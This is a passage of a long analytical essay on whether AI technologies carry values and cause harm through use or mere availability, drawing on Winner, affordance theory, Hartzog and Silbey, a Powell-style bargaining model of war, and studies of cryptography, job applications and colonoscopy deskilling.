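Without Moses, Winner would lose his most memorable example of somebody building a prejudice into a structure, but most of his argument would stand. His examples of buildings that shut out disabled people and the tomato harvester that put pickers out of work don't depend on bad intentions, so doubts about Moses's motives don't affect them. James Sumner, another historian in the mailing-list discussion, had always found Winner's argument about nuclear power stronger than the one about the bridges. Heyndels adds that the neutrality thesis says objects *cannot* have values, so an imaginary bridge would refute it as well as a real one. That is true, but an imaginary bridge doesn't show how often such things happen.

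Joerges's point about authorization also needs a qualification. A rule against buses and a bridge too low for buses have the same effect when the road opens. But if people change their minds, a legislature can repeal the rule quickly, while the bridges would have to be rebuilt one by one. A physical structure can therefore keep a policy in effect after most people have stopped supporting it. An agency's loss of the staff who knew how to work without AI can do the same.

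The constructivists are also right that, even if Winner's account were entirely true, the bridges excluded poor people only because poor people came by bus. Joerges notes that in the sociologist Bruno Latour's view, the bridges would also discriminate against luxury buses. If the rich had taken buses and the poor had driven, the same bridges would have kept the rich off the beach.

The argument about the two countries is therefore incomplete. Comparing them shows that a country's laws affect how much harm the AI does. But comparing the second country before and after it got the AI would show that the AI also made a difference, because the clerks had jobs until then. The clerks could reasonably complain about the law, the AI or both, and knowing that the law could have been kinder doesn't help them much if nobody is going to change it.

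### Winner's reply to the constructivists

Winner answered Pinch, Bijker and their colleagues in a 1993 essay, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He grants that they are good at explaining why one design beats its rivals, but complains that they stop there, so that "the consequences of prevailing are seldom a focus of study". A history of the air tyre can end when everybody has accepted it, but a history of the tomato harvester that ended when all the growers were using it would leave out what happened to the pickers.

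He also asks who decides which social groups are relevant. In the standard version of the method, a group is relevant if it explicitly gives the object a meaning. This works for the bicycle, which people could see in the street and argue about, but it works badly for people who were kept out of the discussion or didn't know there was one. A job applicant whose CV an AI rejects may never learn that the AI exists, so she gives it no meaning, even though she lost an interview because of it.

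Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman make a related criticism in *The Social Construction of Technology*. They argue that the original framework doesn't adequately account for the structures that influence how a technology develops, and they want to add ideas from organisational sociology and political economy. For example, an employer and a job applicant may both have a view of what a hiring AI is for, but the employer may have more influence over it because the employer is paying for it.

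A constructivist could accept all this and add the missing groups, which would be consistent with the bicycle study. But to find people who have said nothing, a researcher has to start from what the technology does and look for the people it affects. The researcher is then studying consequences, as Winner wanted.

Winner also objects that constructivists avoid judging whether a result was good. Reiber (2026), in *Working towards a dialectical understanding of the political ideology within technological projects*, thinks such judgements are already part of technical work, partly because engineers decide what to treat as fixed. He examines *Mechanism Design for Social Good*, a research programme that uses algorithms to improve access to goods such as housing and jobs. Its researchers take the housing market as given and look for better ways to allocate homes within it. An obedient AI with that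 task could shorten a waiting list without anyone asking why there were so few homes. Pitt could accept this example, because the researchers made the assumption about the market. But that assumption would affect the people on the waiting list through the software, and most of them would never meet the researchers.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a position close to the constructivists' in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will depend on how institutions adopt it. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

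Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. An AI might be an excellent trader, but it has no power over a bank's money until the bank connects it to an account. They think people can limit this power by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and restricted access, even as capability grows. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing the model alone. A persuasive email might be marketing or fraud, depending on what the sender does with it, and the model often lacks that information. Their position is close to Pitt's view of guns, although they accept that AI could worsen inequality and concentrate power.

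Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about pace are easier to check. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change, so the largest economic effects will probably take decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around the motors, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

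Capability has since grown very quickly, especially in programming. This doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that adoption lags behind capability. The growth in users doesn't either, because many of them may ask only a question or two a week.

Evidence from workplaces is a better test, and it differs by industry. American figures on jobs and pay are mixed and don't clearly show AI replacing workers on a large scale, so slow adoption still fits the evidence for the economy as a whole, but not for software. Less than two years after Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, AI was doing much of the work of building new AI, whereas electric motors took decades to change the factory. Programmers can test code by running it, and they don't need a new building or, usually, a regulator's permission. A hospital that wants an AI to prescribe drugs needs much more than a software company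 does. Software may therefore be an exception, but it is an important one because faster work on software can produce better AI for every other industry.

If adoption is slow elsewhere, governments have more time to respond, though competition might keep them from using it. Slow change can still do lasting damage, since over several decades people could lose influence without facing any decision that seemed worth fighting.

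The average pace of adoption is also a poor guide to harms that a single person or group can cause. Mass layoffs require thousands of companies to reorganise, but a criminal group that wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. The group could start using a new AI the week it came out, while the hospital was still waiting for approval to buy one for its defence.

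## The view that technologies invite some harms without forcing them

On this view, a technology can make some harms more likely without forcing anyone to commit them. The view uses the idea of an affordance, which is an action that an object makes possible or easier for a particular user in a particular setting. For example, a new AI might reduce the effort a criminal group needs to attack a hospital, but the group still decides whether to attack. Describing the attack as an affordance accounts for both the AI's effect and the group's decision, whereas blaming only one of them leaves the other out.

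### From ponds to telephones

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" in the 1960s. In *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford* (Laddapong, 2021), the sociologist Jenny Davis explains that his interest grew partly out of studying how Second World War pilots handled their planes. In 1979, Gibson defined affordances as what an animal's surroundings offer it, "either for good or ill". An affordance is a relation between the animal and its surroundings. For example, the surface of a pond will hold up a water insect but not a person. Affordances can also depend on society, since a postbox lets people send letters only where there is a postal service.

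Donald Norman brought the idea to design in 1988 with *The Design of Everyday Things*. He was mainly interested in whether people can tell what an object lets them do. A flat plate on a door shows people where to push, while a handle makes them want to pull, even if the door only opens the other way. An AI's chat window gives hardly any such clues. The same empty box could belong to a model that only writes poems or to one that can also find security flaws in a bank's software, and many users will never discover which they have.

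In 2001 the sociologist Ian Hutchby used affordances to find a middle way between technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society by its own logic, and social construction. Some constructivists had compared technologies to texts, which different readers can interpret differently. Hutchby replied that an object's physical properties limit which interpretations people can act on. People can treat a telephone as a tool for business, gossip or emergencies, but they can't use it to boil water. For Hutchby, affordances limit what people can do without determining what they will do.

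### Davis's six mechanisms

Saying only that an object affords an action isn't very informative. *Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) responds to complaints that writers define the idea inconsistently, treat affordances as all or nothing, and ignore differences between users. It distinguishes six mechanisms, which Davis later made the basis of a book, *How Artifacts Afford*. The mechanisms' names are metaphors and don't imply that objects want anything. The examples here are from an imaginary AI assistant in an office.

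| Mechanism | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The design prompts an action that the user can easily decline | A pop-up offers to summarise each new email |
| Demand | The user has to do something in order to continue | Staff must agree to have their chats recorded before they log in |
| Encourage | The design makes an action easy and attractive | A finished letter takes ten seconds |
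| Discourage | The design makes an action difficult but possible | Turning off data sharing takes six menus |
| Refuse | The design makes an action impossible | The assistant has no connection to the payroll files |
| Allow | The design permits an action without pushing either way | Staff can write in English or French |

Requests and demands come from the design, while encouraging, discouraging and refusing concern something the user might already want to do. Allowing can apply to either. One feature can do several of these things. Facebook's gender menu, an example from The Society Pages in 2015, demanded that every user choose a gender. It allowed more answers than male and female but, unlike a blank space, refused any answer that wasn't on the list.

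How strongly a mechanism works depends on three conditions, which Davis calls perception, dexterity, and cultural and institutional legitimacy. Perception is what a user knows about the object's functions, dexterity is the user's ability to operate it, and legitimacy is how far society supports that person in using it. A staircase allows most people to go upstairs but refuses someone in a wheelchair. A locked medicine cabinet may refuse a patient and allow a nurse, although both know how to turn a key.

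### One AI and three users

Suppose a dictator, a civil servant and a student in the same country each have an account with the same AI, which perfectly obeys whoever is using it. Any of them could ask it to list everyone who has criticised the government.

The dictator's aides know the AI can do this and know how to ask it, and no law stops him from opening every file in the country. The AI makes it much more tempting for him to make the list, because work that used to take his secret police months now takes an afternoon.

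The civil servant knows the records better than he does and has the skill to search them. But the system logs each search, and she could lose her job for an unauthorised one, so her surroundings discourage her from searching. If the dictator orders her to make the list, the same log will show whether she obeyed. Her workplace then demands the search it used to discourage, though her knowledge and skill haven't changed.

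The student may be better at using AI than either of them, but she has no access to government files. She could search public posts, at the risk of someone reporting her. The system prevents her from doing most of the task, even though the AI would help.

The pattern changes if the task is a 2,000-word essay on the history of taxation, which the dictator has no use for. The civil servant might use the AI to write a briefing that her minister will only skim. The student is worried about her deadline and her mark, so having the AI encourages her to hand in work she hasn't done. The main harm would be to her own education, whereas the dictator's list would harm other people.

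A perfectly intent-aligned AI never refuses its operator, so all the discouragement and refusal in these examples comes from passwords, logs, laws and missing data. The dictator can remove most of these obstacles by decree, so they are least effective against the user who could do the most damage. A model that declined to list dissidents would be one more obstacle, although he might be able to have it retrained.

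### Klenk's argument against designers' intentions

Many philosophers reject the idea that technology is value-neutral, but they disagree about how an object comes to have values. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes think an object embodies a value if its designed properties can contribute to that value and its designers meant them to. On their account, a sea dyke embodies safety because engineers designed it to protect people from floods. A kitchen knife may help someone eat well, but it doesn't embody health, because nobody designed it for that.

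Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, raises two main problems with van de Poel and Kroes's account. One is that it cannot explain how an object's values change. People use things in ways their designers never expected, such as playing religious sermons on portable cassette players. On this account, an object could lose its original value by ceasing to work, but it couldn't acquire a new one, because nobody can change what its designers intended.

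The other problem is that intentions are hard to discover. A designer might have chosen wood because it was cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and we can't tell which from the finished object. Design documents help, but someone could copy a prototype exactly and write down quite different aims, so two physically identical objects might embody different values.

This could easily happen with AI. One company could publish a model designed for translation, and another could copy the file to spy on people. It would be strange to say that the two identical files had different values. The long dispute over what Robert Moses wanted from his bridges is another reason not to rely on intentions.

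Klenk proposes looking instead at affordances, the actions an object makes more likely in given circumstances. He considers them response-dependent, meaning they depend partly on how people respond to the object, much as whether a joke is funny depends partly on its audience. He argues that people can have reason to value such properties for their own sake, and that objects can therefore be good or bad. This fits the intuition that an AK-47 is more of a problem than a sponge, whatever their makers intended.

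Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) also set designers' intentions aside in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*. They count a feature of an AI's interface as harmful if it has bad effects on users, partly because intentions are difficult to determine.

Klenk's claim about likelihood is more useful here than his claim about value, because a rifle that makes killing more likely can leave people worse off even if Joseph Pitt is right that tools are neutral. Intentions still matter for blame, since a designer who wanted the killings deserves more blame than one who failed to foresee them.

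Like any causal claim, the claim that a technology makes a harm more likely needs a comparison. A rifle makes killing more likely than having no gun would, but perhaps not more likely than the shotgun its owner would otherwise have bought.

### When a system affords almost everything

A rifle has only a few uses, so it is fairly easy to say which actions it makes more likely. A general-purpose AI can help people develop a vaccine or make a poison, draft a contract or commit fraud. If it makes nearly every action easier, it may not seem to favour any of them.

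But the same help can affect people differently. Suppose writing a complaint to a public office takes three hours. A thousand people have grievances serious enough that they would each spend ten hours on them, and another 50,000 have minor ones they would spend half an hour on. The office gets 1,000 complaints, all serious. If an obedient AI then cuts the time to five minutes for everyone, the office gets 51,000 complaints, of which about 2% are serious, because the effort had held back only the people with minor grievances.

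So a general-purpose AI should most affect things people already wanted to do but didn't because they lacked the time, skill or helpers. Some of these things are good. The old system may also have kept out people with serious grievances who were too ill to write for three hours. To predict whether the AI will do more harm than good, we have to find out which people the difficulty was stopping.

Another approach is to look for an affordance that a system has across many tasks. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, suggests one he calls "experience-as-real", meaning that people readily experience what the system produces as if a person had produced it. He describes a woman in a café confiding in a chatbot as if it were an old friend who listens patiently and never interrupts. Users can respond to a chatbot in this way without believing that it is conscious.

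Klenk thinks this affordance applies to AI advisers, companions and collaborators, but not to a program that only classifies data. He doesn't settle whether the affordance is good. Perfect intent alignment wouldn't remove it and might well strengthen it, since a friend who always tries to do what you want can be easier company than one with wishes of their own.

### Hartzog and Silbey on how AI destroys institutions

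The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey make a much stronger claim about what AI affords. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they argue that AI systems are likely to destroy the rule of law, higher education, the free press and democratic life, even without misuse. According to Hendrix's summary in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (2026), they think AI does most of this damage while working exactly as intended. If so, perfect intent alignment would do little to prevent it.

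Hartzog and Silbey use "institution" to mean the shared norms and expectations of a field such as medicine or education, which organisations like hospitals and universities put into practice. An institution lasts because people inside and outside it accept its rules, and because its members can question those rules and gradually change them. They argue that three affordances of AI undermine this.

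Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI undermines expertise whether it is right or wrong. If it is usually right, staff hand their work over to it and get out of practice, and beginners no longer learn the job from experienced colleagues. If it is wrong, somebody has to find and fix the errors, or the public suffers from them. They also say that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces truly original ideas, which is hard to maintain given the theorems AI has recently proved. But their point about beginners doesn't depend on that claim, and it may become stronger as AI improves, because an employer with an excellent AI has less reason to train anyone.

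They also say that AI short-circuits decisions, meaning it removes the points where people would normally stop to think or object. For example, if an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that her costs have gone up. The moral choice about whose care to pay for has moved to the system's developers, and she is given no reasons that she could dispute.

Hartzog and Silbey add that institutions need people with the courage to disobey. They give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and didn't report an attack. But a competent intent-aligned AI might have done the same, because it would try to do what its operator wanted, and the Soviet government presumably didn't want to start a nuclear war by mistake. Whistleblowers are a better example, because an AI that perfectly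 obeyed a corrupt official would never report him.

Finally, they argue that AI isolates people. Someone who can ask an AI has less reason to ask a colleague, and someone used to its flattery may lose patience with people who disagree. They cite a study of "workslop", AI-generated work that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of the people who received it, 54% came to see the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. The study shows that poor AI work can damage relations between colleagues, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that does the work well. The worry there would be that colleagues no longer need to talk to each other.

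### What could happen to a university

The three affordances could work together at a university. The student with the essay uses AI to write it and gets a good mark without learning much. If enough students do this, a degree becomes poor evidence that its holder knows anything. Some of these students later become researchers, and peer review depends on researchers who can tell good work from bad.

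Teachers face the same temptation. Hartzog and Silbey mention a student at Northeastern University who objected that a professor had used ChatGPT to prepare class materials. They expect that students who discover such use will lose faith in their teachers, and that the university will then have trouble justifying its fees and its investment in staff and laboratories. They also think that AI steers researchers towards questions with numerical answers, at the expense of the humanities, and tends to produce average work that crowds out exceptional ideas.

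The beginning of this chain is the best supported part. In *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity*, Sag tells his colleagues at Emory's law school that generative AI has made every assessment except a supervised exam essentially worthless as a measure of what students know. He also says that the obvious response is to bring exams back into the classroom, and that many of his colleagues have done so. Students still have the same AI, but in Davis's terms, the take-home essay "encouraged" them to use it for their answers and the exam room "refuses" that use.

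Supervised exams solve only part of the problem. Nobody can write a dissertation in a three-hour exam, and an exam can show that a student hasn't learned something without making her learn it. Still, the later steps in Hartzog and Silbey's argument are much less likely to follow if universities respond to the earlier ones.

One of their footnotes describes universities doing this with an earlier technology. Companies offered law schools cheap access to legal databases on condition that they trained students to use them, which encouraged dependence on the companies. Some universities avoided this dependence by building free public databases.

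### "Anathema" and "death sentence"

Hartzog and Silbey call AI "anathema" to what makes institutions work and "a death sentence for civic institutions". They say it would do substantial damage "even in its most optimal deployments". Affordances can't support a claim about every setting, because an affordance makes an action easier only for some users in some settings.

Hartzog and Silbey's argument relies partly on their definition of affordances as properties of objects that suggest how people can or should use them. For Gibson and Davis, an affordance also depends on the user and the surroundings. Leaving these out makes it easy to mistake what AI does in a badly run office for what it does by nature.

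They conclude, more mildly, that institutions will fall if people fully embrace AI and deploy it indiscriminately, and that a lack of rules leads to this collapse. They recommend banning some practices outright, such as facial recognition surveillance, and starting with local reforms in schools and town governments. These steps would be sensible against a serious danger but wouldn't help much if the collapse were certain. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss this tension in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, along with the case for replacing general-purpose AI tools with ones built for a particular institution. Even Marcus, who enthusiastically supports the criticism in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, thinks it applies to current approaches and not to every possible AI.

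Hartzog and Silbey's better argument for their strong conclusion is about people. Staff are busy and budgets are tight, so it is unrealistic to expect everyone to resist AI's daily shortcuts indefinitely. Commercial pressure also tends to weaken safeguards. This could explain how a harm that nobody is forced to commit becomes almost universal. But the argument depends on incentives, which differ between institutions and can change. Many of Sag's colleagues went back to supervised exams even though they had an incentive to save themselves trouble.

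It is also unclear what Hartzog and Silbey think AI is worse than. Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, raises this question in a reply summarised in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* He thinks they mostly compare AI with ideal courts and universities, although they admit that institutions are already fragile. But someone who can't afford a lawyer, for instance, usually has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help at all.

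Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell, thinks Perlman's question is somewhat beside the point. He values Hartzog and Silbey's focus on the norms and relationships that give institutions their purpose, and suggests reading them as arguing for precaution because the loss could be catastrophic and irreversible. He also thinks respect for institutional roles was already collapsing, so AI would be accelerating a collapse it didn't start.

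Perlman's question still needs an answer. Precaution can justify acting against an unlikely disaster, but it doesn't make the disaster more likely. And if trust was already falling, only the additional fall caused by AI counts as harm from AI. Hartzog and Silbey make a good case that AI will weaken institutions that adopt it carelessly, but they don't show that it will destroy institutions that adopt it with care.

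### Can the account predict anything?

The main objection to explaining harm through affordances is that a theorist can always find a suitable affordance once the outcome is known. For example, the theorist can say that AI affords cheating if students cheat, or tutoring if they learn faster.

Liao and Holz (2025) propose that people build an internal model of the world from limited information and infer from it what they can do with an object. Affordance theories have traditionally assumed that people perceive this directly, which Liao and Holz argue doesn't explain how people learn about affordances, misperceive them or choose between several. Something like their account is needed for AI, because the user faces a blank text box and has to guess what they can do with it.

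The best reply to the objection is that the idea of affordances gives testable predictions about how outcomes will differ between users and settings. Suppose two universities give their students the same AI, but one relies on take-home essays and the other on supervised exams. If AI determined the outcome by itself, learning should suffer about equally at both. If AI merely served the aims students already had, those who sincerely meant to do their own work should be fine at both. On the affordance view, even the sincere students should hand over more of their work to the AI at the university that relies on take-home essays, especially near a deadline.

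Some evidence of this kind already exists for individual users. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 27 articles on harmful interface designs in AI. In one study they discuss, researchers told people that an AI's motives were good, evil or neutral, and this changed how people interacted with it even though the model was the same. Another study looked at people who wanted to keep their ChatGPT history without letting the company train on their chats. They could do this only through a request form hidden in a page of frequently asked questions, and none of the participants managed to use it. A list of the system's features would have included this opt-out, but Davis's condition of perception explains why the participants didn't use it.

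These effects are far less severe than the collapse of a university, and Davis's scheme gives no way to calculate the size of an effect. Ibrahim and colleagues use it to generate hypotheses that researchers must then test. A university could run such a test by keeping take-home essays in half of its courses for a year, moving the rest to supervised exams, and giving all students the same unannounced test at the end.

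## Does harm need use, or is possession enough?

An experiment with essays and exams would measure harm from use, because students learn less only if they hand their work over to the AI. Showing that possession or availability does harm requires a case where people ended up worse off before anybody had used the capability, or where the people who suffered were not the ones using it. A few recent events and studies come close, though some are much better evidence than others.

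### Encryption weaknesses that no attacker has used

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

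The researchers used AI to find the weaknesses, but nobody has reported an attack that exploits them. The labs may not be able to carry one out yet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The US government asked the labs to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

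The discovery had large effects anyway. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But on the same day, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI changed the target for completing their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

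Bitcoin also fell sharply. Its owners authorise payments with cryptographic signatures, so anyone who could forge a signature could spend their coins. On 3 December the price fell 14%, from more than $59,000 to about $51,000 (CBS News, *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*). By 5 December it was near $43,000. The companies' reassuring statement lifted it by about $1,400 within three minutes, but the gain was gone by mid-afternoon (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found*, 2026).

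An analyst quoted in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) attributed a significant part of the selling on 3 December to fears about cryptography. The timing supports him, but this is a single episode with nothing to compare it to, and prices can fall for several reasons at once.

So people lost money because they had heard about a capability that no attacker had used. If the companies had kept the discovery secret, the price would presumably have stayed where it was. It is also unclear whether the owners were worse off overall. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, so if they do affect Bitcoin, it was already riskier to own than people had thought. Anyone who sold at $51,000 lost money compared with the day before, but did better than someone who held on until the 5th.

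Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, expects a rushed migration to be far more expensive than a planned one and warns that it could take important systems down. But organisations were already migrating because of quantum computers, so only the added expense and risk of hurrying count against the AI. There is also a benefit, since a hostile government might have found the same weaknesses later and kept quiet about them.

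A better complaint is that a few companies and officials know which algorithms are weak while everyone else has to guess. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the increasingly dire speculation that followed. Some people feared that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable, although the experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Publishing the details would have ended the guessing but also helped attackers. Once the companies had the capability, at least one of these problems was unavoidable.

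Some of the damage may already be under way. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted data now so that they can unlock it once AI breakthroughs mature. If someone copied a medical record this year, they would still have it after the hospital upgraded its encryption. The patient's privacy would then depend on whether anyone ever developed a way to decrypt that copy.

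Better intent alignment would not have prevented any of this. The companies test their models' cryptographic abilities on purpose, and a more obedient model would have found the same weaknesses. The companies say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, which makes the models less obedient to some users.

### Why a state might attack before its rival has the AI

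A much worse harm, war, could also begin before anyone used the capability. War destroys part of what states are fighting over, so some peaceful division would usually leave both sides better off. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives one reason they fight anyway. A state that expects to become much stronger can't credibly promise to respect the division later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

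In this hypothetical example, two states, North and South, are dividing a prize worth 1 a year. Each values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. If they fight a war, the winner takes the prize permanently and each side loses 0.1 a year. North has a 50% chance of winning now. Next year South will have a powerful AI that obeys it perfectly, and North's chance will fall to 20%.

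If North attacks now, it can expect (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4.0. South can expect 4.0 as well, so the war wastes 2.0 of the 10. An even split would give each 5.0, so both would prefer it to fighting.

Next year, South could get (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7.0 by going to war, so it won't settle for less. That leaves at most 3.0 for North. South can also give North the entire prize this year, so its best credible offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7 to North. North can get 4.0 by attacking, so it attacks.

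Even the figure of 3.7 depends on South being generous once it has the AI. If South takes everything it can, it will leave North only what North could get by fighting at that point, which is (0.2 − 0.1) × 10 = 1.0. Peace would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9 to North.

| | Value to North today |
|---|---|
| An even split that South keeps to forever | 5.0 |
| Attacking now | 4.0 |
| The most that South can credibly offer | 3.7 |
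| Peace, if South later takes all it can | 1.9 |

Powell gives a general condition for when bargaining breaks down like this. Let *B* be the value of the whole stream, *δ* the discount factor, and *M* what a state can secure by fighting. War follows when

*δM*(South, next year) − *M*(South, now) > *B* − [*M*(South, now) + *M*(North, now)].

The left side measures how far power is shifting, and the right side measures how much the two states save by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 7.0 − 4.0 = 2.3 and the right side is 10 − 8.0 = 2.0.

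The AI does nothing in this story and doesn't exist when the war begins. Expecting a rival to possess it is enough to start the war. The AI's obedience makes matters worse, because North's chance falls to 20% only if the AI reliably does what South's generals ask.

The example assumes that both states know all the numbers and judge a gamble only by its average payoff. It also assumes that a war would settle everything for good and stop the AI, that the shift in power comes all at once, and that South can't slow the shift down or share the technology.

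The result is also sensitive to the assumptions. If the AI cut North's chance only to 25%, South could credibly offer 4.15 and there would be no need to fight. If war cost each side 0.12 a year instead of 0.1, South could offer 3.88, while attacking would be worth only 3.8. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fraction of the prize. If that fraction were a fifth, attacking would still be worth 4.0, but South could offer 4.24. However, if South would take everything it could, North would still attack after any one of these changes.

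Much therefore depends on whether North can trust South to be moderate. To match the 4.0 that North can get by attacking, South has to promise to leave it about 3.33 next year instead of 3.0. South would gain 0.33, only a third of a year's prize, by breaking that promise and fighting. North could believe the promise if the penalty for breaking it were larger than that gain. But if South could otherwise take everything except North's 1.0, the penalty would have to be more than 2.33.

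Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why such a penalty is hard to arrange. They discuss how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A government might stake its reputation on a promise, but a country that dominated the world might no longer care much about its reputation. Its leaders could also be replaced, or become more aggressive once they had that much power.

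Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rival is unsure what the AI will be able to do, and the example supports their view. Suppose the AI might turn out to have no military value, in which case North's chance would stay at 50%. If South would be generous, North should attack only if it is more than 89% sure that the AI will work as feared. The threshold falls to 22% if South would take all it could.

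States can also bargain over power itself. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't simply limit its own future strength, as states have done by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. South could agree to build a weaker AI that left North a 25% chance, if North could check that it had, but a model on a server is harder to inspect than a demilitarised zone.

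Giving both states the same AI might not help either. Suppose their AIs are equally good and obedient, but whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, and war destroys a fifth of the prize. A surprise attack is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize to either state. They can't both get that much, so no division satisfies them both. Powell shows that this is the same problem, because a state that holds back gives its rival the advantage of striking first.

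No state has gone to war over a rival's AI, so all this shows only that such a war could be rational. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree dramatically about how likely one is. Models like this one can't resolve the disagreement, because small changes to the numbers switch the predicted outcome from war to peace.

### True reports that politicians dismiss as fake

Good fakes make it easier for liars to deny genuine recordings, a benefit that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". It looks like a harm from availability, because a politician can deny a real recording without making a fake, as long as voters know that somebody could have made one.

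Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether such denials work. They showed people reports of real political scandals, followed by different responses the politician might have given. Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician, including among people outside his party, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing.

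But the denials worked against written reports and were largely ineffective against video. A harm from AI should show the opposite pattern, because convincing fake video used to be very hard to make, whereas people could always invent a written story. The false denials also didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

The experiments predate today's video generators, so the result for video might be different now. They also didn't vary what AI could do or what people believed about it. To find out how much of the dividend comes from AI, researchers could show half the participants how easily anyone can now fake a video, then ask all of them about a scandal captured in genuine footage. If the politician's denial worked better on the half who had been shown this, their knowledge that the technology was available would be causing the harm.

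People have tried this argument outside surveys too. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers resisted questions about recorded statements by Elon Musk, arguing in part that famous people like him are targets for deepfakes. The judge found the argument deeply troubling. Most voters watching a clip on their phones can't call witnesses or examine the original file, as a court can.

Intent alignment hardly matters here. The liar may never have used an AI, and if the recording is genuine, no AI made it.

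### Job applications that stopped being informative

*Making Talk Cheap*, a 2025 paper by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, studies a similar loss of trust in job applications. Tailoring an application to a particular job used to take time. Good workers were more willing to spend that time, so employers could learn something about applicants from how carefully they had tailored their applications. Now anyone can use a language model to tailor one in seconds.

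Galdin and Silbert used data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post jobs and freelancers apply for them. They had a language model score how closely each application fitted the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who sent tailored applications before these models became widely available, but not afterwards.

They then built a mathematical model of the market, fitted it to the data and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often than before. Some workers benefited, since those in the bottom fifth were hired 14% more often. These figures come from the simulation, not from a count of actual hires.

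A skilled freelancer who still writes her own applications loses out even though she hasn't used AI, because employers can no longer tell her letter from one that took ten seconds. Employers may have stopped trusting letters because they received so many written by AI, which would be harm from other applicants' use, or because they knew that anyone *could* have used it, which would be harm from availability. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and both probably contributed.

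An earlier experiment points the other way. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton studied nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market and found that those who got algorithmic help with the writing in their CVs were 8% more likely to find work. If bad writing had been a useful warning of a weak worker, employers who hired the jobseekers who got help should have been less satisfied, but the researchers found no evidence that they were.

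The two findings are compatible. Help with grammar and phrasing can make a worker's abilities easier for an employer to see, whereas an AI that writes the whole letter can hide them. The benefit of the CV tool might shrink if every jobseeker had it, since part of the gain could have come from looking better than applicants without it.

Each applicant's AI did what its user wanted, so better intent alignment wouldn't have preserved the signal. Better alignment would probably have destroyed the signal faster, because a more helpful AI writes more convincing letters for people who can't do the job.

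### Colonoscopies after doctors got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology on how doctors' own detection rates changed after they had worked with such a system.

Four centres in Poland introduced the AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor had the AI switched on. This let Budzyń and colleagues compare 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 that doctors did without the AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

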